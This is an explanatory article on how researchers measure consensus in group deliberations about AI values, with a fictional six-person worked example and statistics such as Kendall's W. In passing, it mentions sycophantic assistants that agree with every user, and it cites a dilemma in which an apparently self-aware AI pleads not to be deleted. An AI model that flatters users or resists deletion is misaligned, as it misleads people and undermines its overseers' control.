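# Measuring consensus formation in group deliberation about AI values

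## Deliberations about AI values and the data they produce

A deliberation is a structured discussion in which people exchange reasons on a question before giving their own judgment. In deliberations about AI values, the question is what principles or priorities an AI system should follow, or what it should be allowed to do. For example, participants might discuss whether a chatbot should refuse a request that might lead to harm, or whether a user's privacy matters more than a complete answer. They usually meet in small groups, where a moderator, either a person or software, shares out speaking time and keeps the discussion to the agenda. Many organisers use a before-and-after design, in which participants privately answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion.

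*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) compares deliberation with polls and focus groups, the more familiar ways of consulting the public. A poll can reach many people, but it covers few judgments, and respondents don't hear each other's views. A focus group goes into detail but is too small to represent a population. Deliberation takes a lot of participants' time, and people with time to spare can end up over-represented.

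### Who holds them, and why

AI companies usually consult the public for the reason OpenAI gives, which is that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot responses on their own, and the company adopted some changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each behaviour without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would need more time for deliberation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes an exercise for a group of companies, including Meta and Microsoft, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents with one another.

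Governments that turn to public deliberation about AI tend to have a decision to make. Reporters in Washington State had shown that city employees were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Partly in response, Snohomish County supported an assembly of 29 residents, who met over three weekends in spring 2026. One sponsor on the county council wanted to know what the public expects, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). In the report from Missions Publiques (2024), a panel of 60 randomly selected Belgians addresses Belgian and European decision-makers after three months of work.

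Even when an assembly is recruited by lottery, its membership also depends on who volunteers. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an assembly whose organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. In response, 734 people answered a questionnaire, 177 volunteered for the four days and 40 took part. The share with a university-level education rose from 44% of respondents to 49% of volunteers, and a weighted draw then reduced it to 37.5% in the assembly.

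Some researchers mainly study the conversation itself. In *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues* (2026), 51 undergraduates in groups of three discussed dilemmas about human-like household robots for 50 to 60 minutes and were told to reach a consensus. A joint answer produced this way partly reflects the instruction to agree as well as the discussion, and it does not show what each member would have written alone.

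### The course of a session

One template for group deliberation is Deliberative Polling, which James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers first poll a random sample, then invite its members to a weekend event and send them balanced briefing materials. At the event, participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and draw up questions, which they put to competing experts and politicians. At the end, they answer the original poll questions again. Fishkin and Luskin also list a third questionnaire, which participants fill in on arrival.

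The difference between people's answers to two questionnaires combines the effects of everything that happened between them. In a Deliberative Poll, that includes the briefing, the experts and the small groups. If the organiser briefs people before the first questionnaire, the difference covers only the session itself. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) separates the stages further by recording each person's stance after a primer on the topic, after a period of reflection and after the group discussion. The change from the second rating to the third therefore covers only the discussion stage. The researchers measured convergence, a fall in the differences between people's private answers, during that stage by how far the two most extreme opinions in each group moved towards each other.

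*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reproduces a two-part questionnaire answered by AI agents. The agents rate their agreement with a list of considerations, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and then rank a list of preferences, with 1 as the highest priority. In the second round, the form includes each agent's earlier answers and a request to update them. Showing earlier answers would matter with human participants, since they could let an old answer stand without thinking the question through again.

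### What STELA asked, and what came out

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project in enough detail to show what a session was like for participants. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the team held eight 90-minute video discussions with 44 people in the United States. Each group had four to six people, all from one of four communities: women (12 people), Latina/o/x (9), African American (11) and Southeast Asian (12). The researchers wanted to hear from historically marginalised communities, which developers rarely involve in decisions about large AI systems.

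Before the deliberation, participants spent about half an hour reading an introduction to chatbots and rating six to nine short conversations between a user and a chatbot. They rated each on a 7-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and gave their reasons. The researchers had produced the conversations by having one chatbot provoke another. They kept the ambiguous ones, because a plainly harmless or offensive reply gives a group little to discuss. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot first replies that the user is probably eligible. After the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it replies that the user no longer counts as underprivileged.

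In the session, a professional moderator led the group through the same conversations and asked people to explain their first ratings and add any further thoughts after hearing from others. After discussing each conversation, everyone privately rated it again on the same scale.

STELA's two sets of ratings could thus have supported a before-and-after comparison, but the article doesn't report one. Its result is a list of 38 rules. Two authors took notes and turned comments into rules, so that a complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against rude or judgemental replies. They then merged similar rules and had four outside experts check the wording against what participants had said.

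In this kind of discussion, participants give reasons, which make the rules more specific. One participant thought the chatbot in the scholarship conversation should have admitted that it could not decide the matter and referred the user to someone who could. Impartiality also mattered more to participants than to developers. When Bergman and colleagues sorted the rules by topic, impartiality accounted for 21% of the participants' rules, compared with 4% of the rules for Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot, and none of the rules for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2.

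However, the list of 38 rules does not show how many of the 44 people would accept a given rule, or whether anyone came to accept it during the session. A rule could be based on one person's comment, even if only one of the two note-takers recorded it. Bergman and colleagues did not ask the groups to reach a consensus, so they call their process not fully deliberative.

### Rankings, ratings and votes

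Counting how many people hold each view requires answers that can be tallied. One option is a ranking, in which each person orders the options from most to least preferred. Ranking forces people to choose between values they would otherwise all call important, but it doesn't show how strongly they prefer one to another. A person who finds safety and honesty almost equally important may give the same ranking as someone who puts safety far ahead.

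An agreement rating is a score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, for how far a person agrees with a statement. Ratings show how strongly people feel, though two people who feel equally strongly may choose different scores. Tessler and colleagues question the assumption that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed directly against another's, and point out that participants can gain influence by exaggerating. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had the same people rank four chatbot responses and then rate criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The ratings help to explain why people preferred some responses to others.

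A vote records only which option a person chose. In 2023, Anthropic had members of the public propose principles for an AI constitution, a written set of rules for training a model, and vote on one another's proposals. In Snohomish County, a recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did. One that failed, on using AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments, received 79%. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, one short of the threshold, and the result doesn't show whether the other six had mild doubts or strong objections.

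### An invented group of six

The data in the following table are fictional. Six people rank four values for an AI system: safety (S), honesty (H), privacy (P) and user autonomy (A), the user's freedom to decide for themselves. SHPA means safety first and autonomy last. They also rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree with the statement "An AI system should refuse any request that could help someone cause harm." Then they discuss both questions with a moderator and answer again.

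| Person | Ranking before | Ranking after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHPA | SHPA | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | SPHA | SHPA | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | HSAP | HSPA | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | AHSP | HSAP | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | PSHA | SPHA | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | HPAS | HPSA | 7 | 6 |

A vote would have shown almost none of this. Safety and honesty tie for top priority both times, with two first places each before the discussion and three each afterwards. If a rating above the midpoint of 4 counts as a yes, the statement gets three yes votes out of six both before and after.

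The *mean*, the sum of the ratings divided by the number of people, hardly changes either, going from 4.5 to 4.67. The main change is in the spread of the ratings, which the *standard deviation* measures. Before the discussion, the squared distances of the ratings from the mean add up to 17.5. Dividing by one less than the number of people gives 17.5 / 5 = 3.5, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 1.87. After the discussion, the same steps give 0.82. Some software divides by six instead of five, which gives 1.71 and 0.75, so two analysts can report different figures for identical data.

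Researchers sometimes use the standard deviation to label agreement. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) had 86 people rate statements about what schools and other bodies should do, also from 1 to 7, and labeled a statement "higher consensus" if its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 or less. The standard deviation of the six people's ratings would cross that threshold during their discussion. But 1.5 was the average standard deviation across the study's statements, so the label only compares a statement with the others in the study and isn't a general standard for consensus.

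A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The correlation between the six ratings before and the six ratings after is 0.92. The people who agreed most at the start still agree most at the end, even though the ratings have moved closer together, so a correlation can be high even when ratings have changed. The same calculation can compare the positions in two people's rankings. The correlation between the rankings of Persons 1 and 4 starts at −0.4, because they put autonomy at opposite ends, and rises to 0.6.

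A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The six ratings changed by +2, +1, 0, 0, −1 and −1, an average of 0.17. A common test, the paired t-test, divides that average by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of people to another. Here the standard error is 0.48 and the p-value is 0.74, which means that changes as scattered as these would often average 0.17 or more, up or down, by chance. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. This test assesses only the average change, not the halving of the spread.

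With more people, a modest shift can give a small p-value. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) matched the answers of 89 people before and after a public lecture at Harvard that had no small-group discussion. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of an AI catastrophe should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85% (p = 0.004). The *median*, the middle answer when all are in order, was "strongly agree" both times. Chance alone would rarely produce a shift like that, but the p-value doesn't show whether the lecture caused it.

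A *confidence interval* is a range of values compatible with the data. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. For the average change among the six participants, the 95% interval runs from −1.06 to 1.39, so the data are compatible with either a fall of about one point on the scale or a rise of more than one. The calculation also assumes that each answer is independent of the others, which is doubtful for people who have just been trying to persuade each other. Hitzig and colleagues had a related problem because each participant judged up to 20 prompts, so they used the person rather than the single answer as the unit of analysis when they computed their intervals.

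In the table, five people changed their ranking and four changed their rating, though some of them might have done so after being asked twice, even with no discussion in between. The group's ratings moved closer together, but safety and honesty are still tied for first place, as they were at the start. The table can't show whether the discussion caused these changes, because it includes nobody who answered both questionnaires without joining the discussion.

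## What counts as consensus

Whether the six people in the invented group reached a consensus depends on what "consensus" means. The word can refer to at least six kinds of agreement, and a group can have one kind without the others.

### Unanimity, majority support and convergence

*Unanimity* means that everyone gives the same answer, so it depends on the question. The six never all give the same ranking, but after the discussion they all place both safety and honesty above autonomy. An organiser could truthfully report the group as unanimous or divided, depending on which comparison they mention.

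*Majority support* means that more than half of the group favours an option. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe a jury of twelve citizens who considered the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through rainforest in northern Australia. At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors. At the end, a majority of seven wanted to close the road, while five still preferred something else.

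Majorities can also contradict each other. Suppose one person ranks safety first, then honesty, then privacy. A second ranks honesty first, then privacy, then safety, and a third ranks privacy first, then safety, then honesty. Two of the three prefer safety to honesty, two prefer honesty to privacy, and two prefer privacy to safety. Whichever value the group puts first, a majority would prefer a different one. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, and when it occurs there is no definite answer to what the majority wants.

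Unlike unanimity and majority support, convergence compares a group's views at two points in time. It can happen without changing the result of a vote. The six people's ratings moved much closer together, but a yes-or-no vote would have shown the group to be as divided at the end as at the start.

### Signing a joint statement

People can accept a joint statement without preferring it to every alternative. Suppose that, before they talked, the six had signed a statement ranking honesty first, then safety, privacy and autonomy, although none of them had given that ranking privately. Each might have signed because they preferred it to having no statement, or to the statement they feared getting instead.

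Dryzek and Niemeyer find this pattern in mediation, where a neutral person helps opponents reach an agreement. Environmentalists may accept "responsible development" because they expect irresponsible development otherwise, although their first choice is no development. They sign after comparing the agreement with the likely alternative, and might refuse if that alternative changed. This is true whether a member, a moderator or a language model drafted the text.

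A *compromise* is an outcome between the starting positions, for which each side gives something up. Opponents can also reach agreement in other ways. In Colorado, 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights, met to advise the state on HIV policy. They agreed on a package that included moral education in schools, which the activists objected to, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians objected to. Neither side had moved to a midpoint. Afterwards, a conversation about whether being gay is a lifestyle choice grew so tense that the mediator suggested everyone go home. A questionnaire about their moral views would probably have shown little convergence.

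The Bloomfield jury didn't compromise either. Before deliberation, stabilising the existing road would have beaten each of the other four options in a two-way vote. Afterwards the winner was closing the road, which was at one end of the range of options.

### Agreement on which values matter

Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that people who disagree about a decision can still agree about the terms of their disagreement. They call this meta-consensus and distinguish it from ordinary consensus at three levels.

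| Level | Consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | People agree on which values should come first | People accept that the other side's values are legitimate |
| Beliefs | People agree on what a policy would do | People accept that the other side's beliefs are credible |
| Preferences | People agree on what to do | People agree on which options are acceptable and what the choice is about |

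People can agree at one level, such as which option they prefer, and disagree at another, such as which values matter most. One group in the Bloomfield dispute cared most about the local community, thought the road helped it, and wanted to keep the road. A second group cared most about the environment, thought the road damaged it, and wanted the road closed. A third also put the environment first, but wanted to keep the road because it believed tourists who used it would spread concern for the rainforest. A vote would put the first and third groups on the same side, even though the third shares its main value with the second.

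The rankings can't show whether the six people in the example have a meta-consensus on values. All six rank the same four values and differ only over the order, but the form supplied those values and required everyone to rank them all. When Person 1 ranks autonomy last, this could mean that autonomy is the least important of four important things, or that an AI system should ignore it. To find out, an organiser would have to ask separately whether each value deserves any weight.

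The organiser would have to ask about meta-consensus both before and after the session, because a meta-consensus found at the end may have existed all along. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite psychological research in which people largely accept the same basic values and differ over priorities. In the Bloomfield jury, nobody opposed environmental or community values at any stage, but the jurors' sense that the two could be compatible grew during the deliberation.

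### Joint judgments that members do not share

If people sign statements that they don't privately prefer, joint answers could differ from private ones in a consistent direction. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) found that joint judgments of moral dilemmas were more utilitarian than private ones. Someone who makes a *utilitarian* judgment approves of whatever brings the most benefit to the most people, even when that means breaking a moral rule.

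In the first experiment in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021), 73 people in 16 groups of four or five read 16 short stories. In one, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would end a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Each person privately rated how acceptable the decision in each story was, from 1 to 7. The groups then discussed half of the stories and gave each a joint rating. Afterward, everyone privately rated all the stories again.

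The joint ratings were more utilitarian than the members' private ratings both before and after the discussion. People agreed to a group judgment and then returned roughly to their original ratings. Keshmirian interprets this as *normative conformity*, which means going along with a group in public without changing one's mind. With only 16 groups, the study could have missed a small private shift, but the joint ratings still differed from the later private ones.

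The reason for the gap is less certain. In a second, online experiment, the joint judgments were again more utilitarian, and participants were less anxious during and after the discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that being in a group reduces the stress of approving a broken rule, but they had not registered this hypothesis in advance. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, a later study, used a statistical model to separate the possible causes. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did but cared just as much about moral rules, which counts against that explanation. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, report a similar shift in groups of language models, through a different mechanism.

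In a deliberation about AI, a group's joint statement and its members' private questionnaires can support different policies. For example, a group might jointly allow a chatbot to deceive one user for the benefit of many, even though most members would privately rate this as unacceptable.

### Which groups reach agreement

Comparing groups that reach agreement with groups that can't gives some idea of how agreement comes about. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) ran their experiment with audiences at two public events and analysed data from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. In one scenario, a laboratory deletes an AI program every night and restarts it in a different version. The program seems self-aware, reports being afraid and asks the researchers not to delete it, but they follow the protocol and delete it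 anyway.

Participants first rated how acceptable each action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. Groups of three then had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a joint rating. Groups that couldn't agree wrote an X. The speakers on stage told participants there was no advantage or disadvantage in reaching consensus.

Groups whose members started closer together agreed more often. Among groups with equally wide disagreements, agreement was more likely when the middle rating was near the midpoint of the other two, as in 0, 5 and 10 rather than 0, 9 and 10. If agreement mainly came from two people outvoting the third, groups like 0, 9 and 10 should have agreed more often. Agreement was also more common when the middle person was confident and the person with the lowest rating was not. The middle person's first rating had the most influence on the joint one. Navajas and colleagues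 call confident people with moderate views "confident grays" and think they act as mediators.

Part of this pattern would appear without any conversation. The researchers asked 98 students to rate the scenarios twice, with an unrelated quiz in between, and then combined their answers into artificial groups of three. Ratings in groups with a midpoint member converged by 0.79 points on average, and those in lopsided groups by 0.70. Some of the advantage of having someone in the middle may therefore come from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme when people answer again. The middle person's confidence made no detectable difference in the artificial groups, so regression to the mean is less likely to explain the confidence result in real groups. Discussion also seems to have changed minds, since 45.5% of people with extreme views changed their rating after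 talking, compared with 12.8% of those who didn't talk. However, the researchers didn't assign confidence at random, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of other traits confident moderates may have, such as patience or being better listeners.

The agreements did not make the Buenos Aires audience as a whole more united. For the AI scenario, the standard deviation of private ratings rose from 3.4 before the discussions to 3.7 after them, and it also rose in two of the other three scenarios. These figures don't rule out convergence within groups, because the groups may have moved further apart from each other. A discussion can also make a group more extreme. The average private rating moved away from the midpoint of the scale in 41.1% of the discussions and towards it in 42.5%. For example, if the members of a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10 all adopt the median rating of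 9, the group's average moves away from the midpoint.

### Groups that have to agree

The groups in Buenos Aires and Vancouver could write an X, but the students who discussed household robots in *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues* had to agree on questions such as whether a robot may collect private data around the clock for an upgrade. When every group has to agree, agreement does not distinguish one group from another. The questionnaire the students answered before the discussions asked only about their backgrounds, so it provides no private opinions to compare with the joint answers.

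The researchers scored 83 student discussions for how far they considered and combined different perspectives. Discussions scored higher when students more often admitted that a question was hard. To the researchers' surprise, discussions scored lower when students more often summarised or extended each other's ideas. The researchers suspect that much of this "building on ideas" was simple repetition and approval, which let a group settle on a superficial consensus and avoid an argument.

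This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Both results had a p-value of 0.04, but the analysis tested 14 kinds of remark, so it would not be surprising if one result fell below 0.05 by chance. The joint answers also may not reflect the students' own views, because the transcripts show at least one student speaking "from the perspective of an environmental group representative".

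### How to count silent members

Even researchers who use the strictest definition of consensus, unanimity, must decide how to treat participants who say nothing. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, shows how much this decision matters. The data come from 100 groups that used text chat to discuss a logic puzzle about which of four cards one must turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. Shao used four methods to count the groups with identical final answers.

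| Scoring rule | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive members keep their last recorded answer | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only the answers that people submitted count | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message count | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted count | 45 | 51.1% |

The first three rows describe almost the same groups, yet the share in agreement more than doubles. The invented group, in which all six people place safety above autonomy after the discussion, shows why. Suppose Person 6 had stayed silent and left the second questionnaire blank. The analyst could handle the blank in either of two ways, neither of them neutral. If the analyst treats silence as an unchanged opinion and carries forward Person 6's first answer, which put autonomy above safety, the group splits five to one. If the analyst ignores the silence and leaves Person 6 out, the group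 is unanimous.

The choice also affects comparisons between people and AI. Shao replayed the discussions with language-model agents, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. Under the first scoring rule, the agents reached full consensus 62 percentage points more often than people when the model answered in its ordinary chat mode. In the groups where every human had posted, the gap was 34 points (85.2% for the agents and 51.1% for people). Silent humans accounted for nearly half of the original gap, since the agents almost never stayed silent.

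The agents sometimes agreed without discussion. When the model ran in its reasoning mode and the agents could not see one another's messages, they gave identical answers in 91% of groups because they had solved the same puzzle separately. Agreement also did not guarantee a right answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, the agents in reasoning mode agreed in 98.7% of groups, and in 74% of all groups they agreed on a wrong answer. Of the human groups, 11% agreed on the right answer and 13% on a wrong one.

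Questions about AI values usually have no correct answer of this kind, and for them the error may be in the opposite direction. In a replay of five classroom discussions about the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, with 20 people in all, the agents changed their initial opinions less readily than the students had, but five groups are too few to establish a pattern.

### Measuring structured disagreement

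Two measures try to detect whether a group's disagreement has become more orderly, even if its members don't agree on what to do.

One measure of consensus is how close a group's preferences are to being *single-peaked*. The five options for the Bloomfield Track, ordered from most to least access, are sealing the road, covering it with gravel, stabilising it, leaving it alone and closing it. A juror's ranking is single-peaked if, on each side of the favourite, options rank lower the further away they are. Someone who ranks stabilising first, sealing second and gravel third does not have a single-peaked ranking, because gravel lies between the other two. If everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same order, majority preferences cannot form a Condorcet cycle. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that this makes it harder for a strategist to change the result by choosing the order of the votes.

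The measure of closeness to this ideal is the largest share of the group whose rankings all fit the same order of the options. In the invented group, the order autonomy, honesty, safety, privacy fits Persons 1 to 5 before the discussion. It doesn't fit Person 6, who ranks honesty first and privacy second, skipping safety, which lies between them. No other order fits all six people. After the discussion, the same order still fits the same five people, and no order fits everyone. The score is five out of six both times, even though five people changed their ranking and the ratings converged.

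A high score doesn't prove that people see the question in the same way. Four options can be ordered in twelve ways, not counting reversals. An analyst who picks the best-fitting order after seeing the data may get a high score by luck, especially in a group of six, even if nobody in the group thought of the four values as a line from autonomy to privacy.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) used data from Deliberative Polls to study whether deliberation brings preferences closer to single-peakedness. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) summarises their argument that discussion can give people a shared idea of what an issue is about, particularly when the issue has received little media coverage. In Sahrani's own computer simulations, cycles became rarer when the simulated voters also exchanged views on where the candidates stood, which supports the argument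 but shows only that the mechanism could work.

Dryzek and Niemeyer report that in an earlier poll, on whether Australia should become a republic, preferences were as close to single-peaked after deliberation as before, but the order that fitted them best had changed. It ran from elitist to non-elitist before deliberation and from republican to monarchist afterwards. The closeness score alone would not have shown this change, which may have been the main effect of the deliberation.

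The other measure, Niemeyer and colleagues' Deliberative Reason Index, grew out of the idea of *intersubjective rationality*. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) proposed this in *The Ends of Deliberation*, together with meta-consensus, as an ideal outcome of deliberation. The idea is that two people should tend to agree on a decision to a similar extent as they agree on the considerations behind it.

To calculate the index, researchers ask each participant to rate a list of considerations and rank a list of options, as the AI agents did in *The Deliberative Deficit*. For every pair of participants, they compute one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. They plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on options along the other. The index is higher when the points are closer, on average, to the diagonal, where the two correlations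 are equal.

The rankings of Persons 1 and 4 had a correlation of −0.4 before the discussion and 0.6 after it. Suppose they had also rated a list of considerations, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.6 both times. Before the discussion, they would have agreed fairly well on the considerations but disagreed on the ranking, with a gap of 1.0 between the two correlations. Afterwards, the gap would have been zero. If the correlation between their ratings of the considerations had been −0.4 both times, the gap would have grown from zero to 1.0, and the pair would have gone from consistent to inconsistent, even though their rankings changed in the same way.

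The index therefore penalises some agreements that other measures would count as successes. In the Bloomfield dispute, some people wanted the road for the community and others wanted it for the rainforest. Their agreement is enough for a joint decision, but the index counts a pair with one person from each group as inconsistent. The result also depends on which considerations the researchers list. If they leave out the reason that moved people most, a sensible change of mind will look unexplained.

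### The case against consensus

Some political theorists think consensus is the wrong goal. Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss two of them, Iris Marion Young and Chantal Mouffe. Young argues that appeals to the common good often favour the powerful, because they require disadvantaged people to set aside their particular concerns and their usual ways of expressing them, such as personal stories. Mouffe regards conflict as a permanent part of politics. She thinks that presenting a consensus as purely rational hides the exercise of power, and that opponents should treat one another as legitimate adversaries without expecting to be persuaded.

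These objections bear on deliberations like STELA, whose organisers wanted to hear from marginalised communities and did not ask them to agree. If they had asked for agreement, a concern that only one or two people raised might have disappeared from the final list of rules. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) raise a similar worry about AI assistants in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. An assistant that agrees with every user may seem to represent many values, even though no user ever encounters a different view. They want assistants to point out conflicts between values, and to change position only for a good reason, not because a user insists.

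Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that the critics need some agreement too. Mouffe rejects positions that would subordinate other people, and her distinction between an adversary and an enemy depends on people accepting that the adversary's values are legitimate. That acceptance is already a meta-consensus, and Mouffe concedes that democracy with many competing values "requires a certain amount of consensus". People also have to agree on less to reach a meta-consensus than to reach an ordinary consensus. The activists and the Christians in Colorado, for example, kept their moral views and still produced recommendations that both could accept.

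The reply works against the claim that all consensus is oppressive, but someone still has the power to decide which values and options count as legitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that political leaders had shaped the opinions Australians brought to the poll on the republic. Opponents of the proposed model had portrayed it as a "politician's republic", which would explain why preferences initially lined up on a scale from elitist to non-elitist. Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that one has to examine how a meta-consensus came about as well as what it contains. In a deliberation about AI, whoever writes the briefing and the questionnaire has much of that influence. The six people could rank safety, honesty, privacy and autonomy in any order, but they couldn't add fairness to the list.

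## Measuring agreement between rankings

Five of the six people in the invented group changed their rankings during the discussion, and the new rankings look more alike. A researcher can measure how much more alike they are by adding up the positions that people gave each option, or by counting the pairs of options that people put in opposite orders. Both methods show that the six moved closer together, but their figures have different chance levels and are easy to misread.

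### The Borda count

The Borda count converts positions into points. With four options, a first place earns four points, a second place three, a third place two and a last place one. Before the discussion, honesty has 18 points, safety 17, privacy 14 and autonomy 11. Afterwards, safety and honesty have 20 each, privacy 13 and autonomy 7. Safety and honesty tie on first places both times, so honesty's initial one-point lead comes from the lower positions.

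The choice of counting rule can move an option from first place to last. In *Group proximity and mutual understanding*, Pigmans (2019) gives an example in which 21 people rank three options. Eight choose the order A, B, C, seven choose B, C, A and six choose C, B, A. Option A wins if only first places count, although 13 of the 21 people rank it last. The Borda count, with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, gives B 49 points, C 40 and A 37.

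A Borda count is designed to order the options rather than measure agreement, but its totals contain some information about agreement. The totals are far apart when people agree and similar when they disagree, because their high and low positions for each option cancel out.

### Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures, from 0 to 1, how similar several people's rankings are. It is based on the spread of the options' totals. Each total is normally the sum of an option's positions in the rankings, not its points, so a popular option has a low total.

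| | Safety | Honesty | Privacy | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank total before | 13 | 12 | 16 | 19 |
| Difference from the mean of 15 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rank total after | 10 | 10 | 17 | 23 |
| Difference from the mean of 15 | −5 | −5 | 2 | 8 |

The next step is to square the differences and add them up. The sum, Q, is 4 + 9 + 1 + 16 = 30 before the discussion and 25 + 25 + 4 + 64 = 118 after it. If all six people had given the same ranking, the totals would have been 6, 12, 18 and 24, and Q would have been 180. W is Q divided by this maximum, so it rises from 30/180 = 0.17 to 118/180 = 0.66. For m people who rank n options, the formula is:

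W = 12Q / (m²(n³ − n))

The expected W for random rankings is 1/m, not 0. W is 0 only when every option has the same total, as *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) points out, and random rankings seldom produce exactly equal totals. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which uses W to compare attacks on neural networks, nevertheless describes a W of 0 as chance agreement.

The reason is that W is an average of *Spearman correlations*, which are the correlations between the positions in two people's rankings. For six people, the correlations of every person with every person form a table with six rows and six columns, and W is the average of its 36 entries. Six of them compare a person with themselves, so they are always 1. If everyone ranks at random, the other 30 have an expected value of 0, because any ranking is as likely as its reverse. The expected value of W is therefore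 6/36, or 1/6, and for m people it is 1/m.

Before the discussion, W in the invented group is exactly 1/6, the average for six people who rank the values at random. How often chance would produce a rise to 0.66 depends on the number of people.

### Comparing groups of different sizes

Comparing W between groups of different sizes is misleading because the chance level depends on the number of rankings. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, used W to check whether language models keep the same order when the topic, role or language of a cultural values test changes. They point out that a W of 0.51 is about twice the chance level with four rankings but almost equal to it with two.

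The same problem arises in a deliberation with one table of three people and another of nine. The chance level of W is 0.33 at the small table and 0.11 at the large one. If both tables score 0.33, only the large one shows more agreement than chance would predict.

One solution is to leave out each person's correlation with themselves and average the rest. The mean pairwise Spearman correlation can be calculated directly from W:

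mean correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

For the six people, it rises from 0 to 0.59. Where two tables both have a W of 0.33, it is 0 for the table of three people and 0.25 for the table of nine. Its chance level is 0 for any group size.

The lowest possible value still depends on group size. The CBU statistics Wiki, a reference site at the University of Cambridge, gives the limit as −1/(m − 1), which is −1 for two people and −0.2 for six. Two people can rank the options in opposite orders, but a third person's order can't be the opposite of both. The three people in the earlier Condorcet cycle example reach their lower limit of −0.5. Each of their options has ranks that add up to 6, so W is 0, which for three people means less agreement than chance.

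### Kendall distance

Kendall distance is the number of pairs of options that two people order differently. Four options make six pairs, so the distance runs from 0 to 6. Before the discussion, Person 1 ranked the options SHPA and Person 4 ranked them AHSP. Both put safety and honesty above privacy, but they disagreed about the other four pairs, so their distance was 4. After the discussion, they disagreed only about safety versus honesty and privacy versus autonomy, so their distance was 2.

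The distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring options needed to turn one ranking into the other, so it can measure how far one person moved between two questionnaires. Person 4 moved autonomy below honesty and then below safety, which takes two swaps. Persons 2, 3, 5 and 6 made one swap each and Person 1 made none, for a total of six.

Like positions, distances can be converted into a correlation between −1 and 1. With six pairs, *Kendall's tau* is 1 minus twice the distance divided by six. For Persons 1 and 4 it rises from −0.33 to 0.33, while their Spearman correlation rises from −0.4 to 0.6. Spearman gives extra weight to an option that moves a long way. For example, HSAP and HPSA are both two swaps from SHPA. HSAP, which involves two separate swaps, has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with SHPA, while HPSA, in which safety drops two places, has a correlation of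 0.4. A study that reports "rank correlation" without saying which one is therefore hard to compare with others.

### The median ranking and group proximity

The median ranking has the smallest average distance to the group members' rankings. With a short list, a computer can find it by trying every order. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a study of how to train language models on people's preferences, compared five models by checking all 120 possible orders. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders, even without ties.

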